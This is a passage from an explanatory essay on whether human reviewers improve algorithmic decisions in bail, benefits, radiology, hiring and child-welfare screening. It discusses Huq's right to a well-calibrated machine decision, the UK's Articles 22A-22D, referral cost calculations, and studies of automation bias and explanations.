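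The best-known modern comparison also concerns bail. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants in New York City would misbehave before trial, mainly by failing to appear in court. Bail was a good test because the law required judges to consider only such risks, not factors such as how much punishment a defendant deserved.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of risk instead of starting with the most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants accused of something minor. Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. This model would have copied the judges' general habits but not their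 variation from case to case, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their errors.

In a simulation, following the first model's ranking reduced crime (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

No court let the model decide, so these figures depend on an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so Kleinberg and colleagues could use the defendants released by lenient judges as a guide to how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. But even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and for those defendants the researchers could only try different assumptions.

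Later work supports a more modest case. Using the same data with weaker assumptions, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges' decisions only where such mistakes occurred improved the results, but replacing all their decisions did so only under some ways of weighing jail against misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score that many American courts use, and found that it was unnecessarily harsh and made more errors than judges working alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a field trial in which giving judges this score did not significantly change their error rates. An office therefore can't cite Kleinberg's results to justify using a different model, or using the same model only to give advice.

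### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, bases a legal argument on this kind of evidence. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers several possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide, and rejects them all. The argument is about decisions by the state, such as those on welfare and bail.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one person looked into it. Huq replies that the law should consider all the errors a system makes, including those that reviewers add. In two studies that Huq cites, probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines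 non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled. The sentencing example is weaker because judges can differ more without being wrong more often.

Huq also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger inspect her life in a hurry, and may prefer a machine that does not judge her. Other claimants would presumably feel insulted if a machine decided their case, so this is a better argument for giving people a choice than for automation.

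Huq's alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who apply it to models whose stated probabilities match what happens. For Huq, the system must also avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. In an essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq recommends enforcing this right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. An auditor would examine the overall error rate, which groups bear the errors, and whether a better design was available.

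This resembles Green's demand for proof, but Green and Huq differ on what to do with a faulty system. Green would keep it out of use until it passed the tests. Huq wants it corrected through the law, and doesn't think its faults automatically justify returning decisions to officials who may be just as bad.

Huq excludes decisions that have a moral component, too little past data, or no suitable outcome to predict. Teacher evaluation may be an example of the last, since critics say no good measure of a teacher's contribution exists. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think such problems are widespread. They argue that automation favours whatever is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. An office that counts late reports, for instance, may stop asking why a claimant was late. Solove and Matsumi agree with Huq that people often review algorithmic output badly, so much of their disagreement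 is about how many decisions are just predictions.

One of Huq's arguments fails in the invented benefits office. Huq says that human review adds little where the law specifies exactly which facts matter, because other facts about the claimant are irrelevant. The law on the supplement does specify what counts as earnings, and it entitled the kitchen assistant to the money. Her complaint would be that the software applied a different rule from the one in the law.

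### Which cases to refer

Even a reliable system gets some cases wrong, so an office can combine automation with referral. For each case it estimates the chance that the system has made an error. It sends the case to a reviewer if

*chance of error × share of errors the reviewer corrects × cost of an error > cost of a review*

Suppose an error costs 2,000 euros, a reviewer corrects 60 percent of errors, and a review costs 30 euros. Reviewing a wrong decision saves 1,200 euros on average, before the cost of the review. Since 30 is 2.5 percent of 1,200, a case is worth referring if its chance of error is above 2.5 percent.

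In a hypothetical set of 10,000 decisions, 8,000 each have a 0.5 percent chance of error, 1,500 have a 4 percent chance and 500 have a 20 percent chance. The expected total is 200 errors.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews (euros) | Cost of errors (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 80 | 300,000 | 160,000 | 460,000 |
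| Refer cases above 2.5 percent | 2,000 | 104 | 60,000 | 208,000 | 268,000 |

Reviewing everything leaves the fewest errors but costs more than reviewing nothing, because reviewers spend most of their time on cases the system almost always gets right. Referring only a fifth of cases to reviewers prevents four fifths as many errors as reviewing them all.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never override a correct decision. If they wrongly override 1 percent of correct outputs, at the same cost of 2,000 euros each, the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 4.1 percent, and the 1,500 cases in the middle group are no longer worth referring. If they wrongly override 5 percent, it rises to 10 percent. The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers correct. If they correct only 20 percent and never override a correct decision, it is 7.5 percent. An office has to measure these rates on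 its own staff.

It also needs trustworthy estimates of the chance of error. If the cases marked 0.5 percent are really wrong 3 percent of the time, the office will skip 8,000 cases that it should have reviewed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk scores report whether the stated probabilities match the outcomes. A system can also report high confidence because of a mistake in its decision frame. Under the income rule, 2,200 was far above the limit of 1,500, so the kitchen assistant's refusal would not have been marked as doubtful. Her claim reached a caseworker only because of the separate overpayment score.

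Finally, some errors cost more or less than 2,000 euros, and some harms have no obvious price. A refusal that makes someone lose her home may cost 20,000 euros, in which case a review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.25 percent. The claimant bears most of the cost of an error, while the office pays for the review. If the office counts only the 200 euros that an average error costs it, it will refer cases only when the chance of error is above 25 percent. A public authority should count the claimant's losses too, but it has a reason not to, because it has to pay reviewers from its budget.

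### The British rules since February 2026

The UK has, at least partly, written this view into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes that they do not cover decisions made before that date.

Article 22A defines the decisions concerned as those with a legal or similarly significant effect and no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft criteria describe such involvement in more detail. Anyone assessing it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

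Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, even in part. An organisation may make such a decision if the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data it is based on. Otherwise there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law. The article also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the Act approves in advance.

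Article 22C's safeguards require the organisation to inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect. They can also add safeguards, but cannot use that power to amend Article 22C.

A British lender can therefore automate loan decisions based on income and repayment history without showing that automation is necessary for the contract, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. A benefits office could also automate the decision on the kitchen assistant's supplement, since earnings are not sensitive data. A disability benefit that depends on medical records would fall under the stricter rule.

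The police have similar rules under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. A person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The law requires this without a request because suspects who don't know about a decision can't contest it.

Articles 22A to 22D include a right to contest decisions but no test of whether a system is reliable enough to make them. Other data protection duties, including those on accuracy and fairness, partly address reliability. According to Inside Privacy, a blog on data protection law, the ICO's draft guidance also stresses checking that systems work properly. However, an organisation does not have to show that its software makes fewer errors than its staff, the main reason Meehl's successors give for trusting such software. Article 22C sets no deadline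 for human intervention and does not suspend the decision until it happens. The planned statutory code of practice on automated decisions could address these points. Rules on how organisations handle data protection complaints have applied since 19 June 2026, according to nibusinessinfo's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

### Who appeals

A right to contest protects people only if those with good reason to complain do so. Huq expects that who appeals will depend more on wealth and education than on the strength of the case. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. If such a method favours wealthy schools, individual appeals could increase that advantage, because wealthy families are better able to challenge a low grade and nobody challenges a grade that is too high.

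Huq also considers allowing appeals only for people whose scores narrowly crossed the threshold, since new information is most likely to change their results, but doubts this would solve the problem. People with weak cases would appeal too, and reviewers can't easily tell who is honest. The restriction would also exclude people whose data is badly wrong. The kitchen assistant's recorded earnings were 700 over the limit, so she would have had no right to appeal.

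Offices often point to the number of appeals and the share that succeed, but these figures are hard to interpret. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 200 appeal and 150 win. Another 100 people appeal correct refusals, and 10 of them win. Only 3 percent of refusals lead to an appeal, which may suggest that claimants are satisfied. The office reverses 53 percent of the refusals people appeal, which may suggest either a terrible system or a generous appeal process. Neither figure shows that 850 wrong refusals remain. A careful check of 200 randomly chosen refusals would find about 20 errors, from which the office could estimate the true total. This is a strong reason for Huq's audits.

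Audits are especially important for refusals because nothing else reliably reveals the mistakes. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Because decision-makers see only their errors of leniency, they may become harsher. A model trained on their records also lacks data on how refused applicants would have behaved.

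### Harm before an appeal, and the second look

An appeal may also come too late. According to Huq's essay, Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85 percent of the flags were false. State law imposes large penalties for such fraud, and the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. A successful appeal might return the money, but it could not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Contesting a decision can also be slow. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case won a ruling in 2019, but the Court of Justice was still clarifying her right to an explanation in 2025.

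An office could reduce this harm by continuing to pay until it has decided a challenge. It would then have to recover the money from people who lose, some of whom could not repay it. For a benefit that covers food or rent, this seems a better risk than cutting off someone entitled to it. Continuing payments helps less with a new claim, where there is no payment to continue.

The review also has to be independent of the original decision. Article 22C requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the decision, so the reviewer may work in the same office and use the same file. Another caseworker with the kitchen assistant's file would probably confirm the refusal, unless she also had the payslips and the authority to question the income rule. An outside tribunal would be more independent, but it would probably take longer and demand more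 of the claimant.

If the kitchen assistant won, the office could also search its records for everyone else on four-weekly pay and correct their refusals without waiting for them to appeal. Software makes this fairly easy, since the same rule produced all the errors and the office can run a corrected version on the old claims. The office would need to have kept those records, and it would have to obtain the pay intervals it never collected and treat her appeal as evidence about the rule as well as about her own case.

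## Whether reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones

If the caseworker had rejected the recommendation to refuse the kitchen assistant's claim, no appeal would have been necessary. But a caseworker who can reject wrong recommendations can also reject right ones, so review removes some errors and adds others. Whether it helps overall depends on how well caseworkers can tell the difference.

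### How review can add errors

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 60 percent of the wrong ones, as in the referral example, and override 5 percent of the right ones. They miss 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations and override 475 of the 9,500 right ones. The office therefore makes 675 errors, compared with the 500 it would have made by following every recommendation.

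To see when review helps, let *W* be the number of wrong recommendations and *R* the number of right ones. The hit rate *h* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the false-override rate *f* is the share of right ones that they reject. Review removes *h × W* errors and adds *f × R*, so it reduces the total only if

*h / f > R / W*

In the example, *h / f* is 0.60 divided by 0.05, or 12, but *R / W* is 19. Reviewers with the same two rates would do some good if the system were worse:

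| Share of recommendations wrong | Right ones per wrong one | Errors without review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 40 | 495 | 535 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when about 7.7 percent of recommendations are wrong. If the system were wrong only 1 percent of the time, they could override at most 6 in 1,000 correct recommendations before they introduced more errors than they corrected, and few people are that careful. A good system's errors are probably also harder to spot, and a caseworker who has not seen a mistake for weeks has little reason to keep looking. A better system is therefore harder to supervise usefully, although the office makes fewer errors overall.

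Overriding more often does not by itself reduce errors. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random rejects 10 percent of the wrong ones (the hit rate, *h*) and 10 percent of the right ones (the false-override rate, *f*), so *h / f* is 1. Overriding at random would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right one. With more options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' override rates don't change with the system's accuracy, and that all errors are equally bad. If a missed error did twice as much harm as a false override, the reviewers in the first example would be worth having, because their 300 corrections would count as 600 against 475 new errors. Referral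 also improves the balance, because a larger share of the recommendations in the selected cases are wrong.

### What an experiment has to record

An office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overrate reviewers who reject many recommendations. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a test must measure both how well people catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar standard, under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

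Researchers also need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice to learn how it changes decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases where a person's first decision differs from the advice. If the person was right and the advice wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on AI and keeping the first decision is incorrect self-reliance. When the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. The same problem arose with the Durham police officers.

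Medical researchers often measure automation bias by how often someone abandons a correct judgement for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, cites a 2017 meta-analysis of the few studies then available on clinical decision support. The meta-analysis found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. More recent radiology experiments show larger effects, at least under test conditions.

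### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

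The first two columns below show the averages that Dratsch and colleagues report. The last column is the average of those two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

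Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. They corrected 45.5 percent of the wrong suggestions and rejected 17.7 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 2.6. Because there were 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, they needed a ratio of at least 2.3 to match the accuracy of accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists had a ratio of about 1, which is hardly better than overriding suggestions at random.

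Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. They scored an average of 4.0 on the experiment's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions, so part of the gap between the two columns may be due to help from right suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated and the experimenters set its error rate. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably affected the results too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which people's first experiences with a system strongly shaped how they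 used it later. A new caseworker whose first week of recommendations happens to be flawless may be influenced in the same way.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published a newer experiment in July 2026, using a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms first on their own and then, six weeks later, with AI that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

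When the AI missed the cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that readers paused on parts of these images slightly less often and for slightly less time, about 0.54 seconds per pause instead of 0.56. These changes are tiny compared with the drop in detection, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

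When the AI wrongly flagged healthy patients, by contrast, readers cleared 39 percent of them, up from 21 percent without the AI. On one healthy mammogram, the AI made three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six readers had marked something on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers can also check the place the AI marked, which they cannot do when it misses a cancer.

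The experiment was small, and every reader used the AI in the second round, so practice or memory could have affected the results. The AI was also wrong in nearly half the cases, far more often than a usable product would be. Still, the difference between misses and false alarms matters for offices, because a caseworker can examine a flag on a claim, but without one she has no hint that the claimant is getting too little.

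Other recent experiments found smaller effects, or effects limited to some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In a study from Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

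Experience helped in both experiments that compared more and less experienced readers, although in mammography even the experts were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The aneurysm experiment had only nine readers in total, too few to conclude that wrong suggestions don't affect experts.

### Hiring and lending

Radiologists can find evidence that a suggestion is wrong in the image itself, whereas recruiters and loan officers usually have to predict how a person will behave. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a three-stage experiment to test whether professionals in hiring and lending would prevent discrimination by an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

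First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To simulate a job, they added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model for each task used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

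Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third used the fair model and a third used the generic one. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant had done well. Those who used the generic model were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who used the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

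The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But people who often ignored the advice still let it reverse their preference between men and women, so frequent overrides would not have proved that oversight was effective.

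The experiment is a better test of whether people resist discrimination than of whether they notice wrong predictions. On the researchers' data, the generic models were right about 91 or 92 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for the fair models, so professionals who wanted to earn money had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitoring the results.

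The professionals also could not investigate an applicant. The researchers had restricted the models to the few facts the professionals saw, so the professionals could add only opinions about how to weigh those facts. A recruiter who can phone a former employer has a better chance of finding a mistake.

Warnings can work when reviewers have information to check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had participants select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly, but those who had read about their own responsibility for the decision did not. People who checked more thoroughly tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this correlation may partly reflect how conscientious they already were.

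Reviewers may also check advice more closely when it conflicts with what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so in this sense they showed no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

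A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no such selective use of advice. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence that officials follow advice selectively is therefore weaker than the second experiment alone suggests. If officials do follow advice selectively, an office could have an acceptable average hit rate and still correct fewer errors for some groups than for others.

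Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use a narrower test of automation bias than the radiology experiments, which test whether wrong advice makes decisions worse. They test whether people trust software more than a human expert. But when a caseworker follows wrong advice from software, the claimant is just as badly off even if the caseworker would have believed the same advice from a colleague.

### People and AI together

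*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. Because the tasks were scored differently, the paper expresses every difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

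People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.23). This loss was 0.27 when participants chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does. Tasks such as writing or making images showed an average gain of 0.19 instead, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, with a gain of 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. This makes sense, since people who are worse than a system at a task will probably also be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

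One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast clearly because its AI was equally accurate in two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who could recognise the birds knew when to ignore the AI. For the hotel reviews, people were only a little better than chance, and their overrides lowered accuracy. This supports Green's doubts about asking staff to check a system that predicts better than they do.

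Supporters of human review can cite the gain of 0.64, and supporters of automation the loss of 0.23, but the two figures measure different things. An office whose caseworkers now decide alone should expect better decisions if it gives them a reasonably good system. An office that already relies on such a system should expect worse decisions if it adds caseworkers who are less accurate than the system. Neither figure reflects fairness or a claimant's interest in being heard.

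The averages are also a poor guide to any particular office, because results varied enormously between experiments. In over 95 percent of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. The average gain in those three was small and, again, too uncertain to rely on. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should study such arrangements more.

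In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues offered a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had had a chance to learn, and found that they usually had not. A typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

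People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17 in the conditions without feedback, and better by 0.12 in those with feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the difference between them is also uncertain. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. In three papers that published results case by case, participants learned over time to follow a more accurate AI, as long as they had useful signals to learn from.

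Berger and colleagues make a good case that the laboratory evidence is too pessimistic about people who could learn, but a real office may not give them that opportunity. Feedback helps most when it is accurate and comes quickly. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim normally hears about it only if the claimant appeals, perhaps a year later, and the appeal may go to someone else. She may therefore learn little from experience about when to trust the system, unless the office regularly checks some of her decisions and tells her the results.

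### The child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones comes from people doing their actual jobs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, which a model calculated from administrative records. The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values into the model. For example, some database queries had returned zeros when the records contained something else.

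De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the workers should have seen. They examined 11,802 reports from before and after the score's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to compare how workers responded to right and wrong scores.

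The workers used the score. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of reports with a very high correct score, up from 58 percent. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Even when one of the model's scores was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a high-risk report as when the system flagged it.

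Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The system marked reports with the highest risk scores for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 57 percent of the reports that the fault had caused the system to mark wrongly, only somewhat less than the 66 percent for all marked reports. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little visible difference to their decisions.

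The hotline's figures do not provide a hit rate or a false-override rate, because the county never expected workers to follow the score every time, and a report with a rightly high score might still not need an investigation. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could check what happened after investigations began. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigated reports whose scores were too low, but in only 15 percent of the others. The hotline workers had thus picked out reports that other professionals also considered serious. There is no similar check on the reports the hotline workers dropped, because nobody visited those families.

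The call workers had several things that participants in a laboratory usually lack:

- **The call itself.** They had heard the allegation, which was not part of the score.
- **The original records.** The county's data system still contained the correct information, so a wrong zero in the model did not hide an earlier case of neglect.
- **Time to look.** They were able to examine the records as well as the score.
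- **Experience without the score.** They had learned to judge reports from the raw information before the county introduced the model.

The decisions also had real consequences, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people may behave differently when an allegation is hypothetical. But because they studied past decisions, they could not test which of these advantages mattered. They ask whether workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

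The workers may not have recognised any score as wrong. If a caller described a badly injured child, a worker would investigate whatever score the screen showed, and the correct score for such a report would often have been high too. The outcome for the child is the same whether the worker detected a fault or trusted the call, but the distinction matters to the county because a worwho merely gives more weight to the call has no reason to report that the system is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if the system had displayed the values behind each score, although they might also have trusted those values and stopped reading the records.

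Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. On the hotline, errors were often detectable because workers had a second source of information. In the kitchen assistant's case the error was not detectable, but if her payslips had been in the file, the caseworker would have had a second source too, much like the hotline workers.

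### A test that would settle the question

In all these settings, wrong recommendations influenced people, and people also rejected advice they should have taken. Researchers call the first result automation bias and the second aversion, but the same reviewers often show both. The studies disagree about the size of each effect, probably in part because reviewers differed in expertise and in access to independent evidence. None of the studies measured both error rates among officials deciding benefit claims.

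A benefits office could use closed claims to test whether reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. An expert panel would first establish the right result for each claim, using payslips and any other evidence the original caseworker lacked. The office would then put the claims into the reviewers' normal queue, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and block any resulting payments or letters. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run a randomised trial with real reports of child abuse, but a test on closed claims would put no claimant at risk.

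The office would randomly divide its caseworkers into three groups. The first would decide without a recommendation, the second would see it from the start, and the third would record their own decision before seeing it. Within each group, half the caseworkers would regularly learn which of their decisions had been right, and half the files would contain the payslips. The office could then calculate the hit rate and the false-override rate under each condition and compare the results with the software's own decisions. Some of the wrong recommendations should come from rules that misread the law, since reviewers may be better at spotting typing errors than at questioning a rule.

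Such a test would have to be large. With 5 percent of recommendations wrong, 1,000 claims would contain only 50 errors. If reviewers caught 60 percent of them, that estimate of their detection rate could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 errors, or 7,400 claims, for each condition the office wanted to measure. The office could save time by including a higher share of errors, but caseworkers who kept finding mistakes would probably become more suspicious than they are in their normal work.

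Closed claims also have a drawback in that a caseworker cannot phone the claimant. The panel could add notes on what the claimant and employer would have said, and release them only to caseworkers who asked. This would show how often caseworkers try to find out more, which none of the radiology or hiring experiments could measure.

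## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

A caseworker who sees only the word "refuse" has little basis for judging the recommendation. An explanation could help her predict what the system will recommend, help her detect its errors, or make her trust it more. These are separate effects. A caseworker who knows the income rule can predict which claims the system will mark without ever noticing that it misreads four-weekly pay. If an explanation increases her trust in the system, she may check its recommendations less.

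### Predicting a model and correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured prediction and error detection separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula, which used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, while others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

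In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those shown the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But they followed the model no more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature version, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

The first experiment tested error detection with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. Transparency therefore did some harm, at least for laypeople working with this model.

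Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that participants overlooked how strange the apartment was because they were busy with the numbers in the formula. Their fourth experiment supports this. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

The readable formula helped the researchers notice the large weight on bathrooms and invent an apartment that would expose it. Unlike the participants, they were looking for a fault in the model rather than pricing one apartment. This supports Rudin's case for readable models when an office tests or audits a system, but not when a caseworker reviews a single claim.

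Trust is the easiest of the three effects to produce. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Reviewers also ask for explanations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted more insight into how the system decided, but this is not evidence that such insight would have helped them find wrong grades.

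### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

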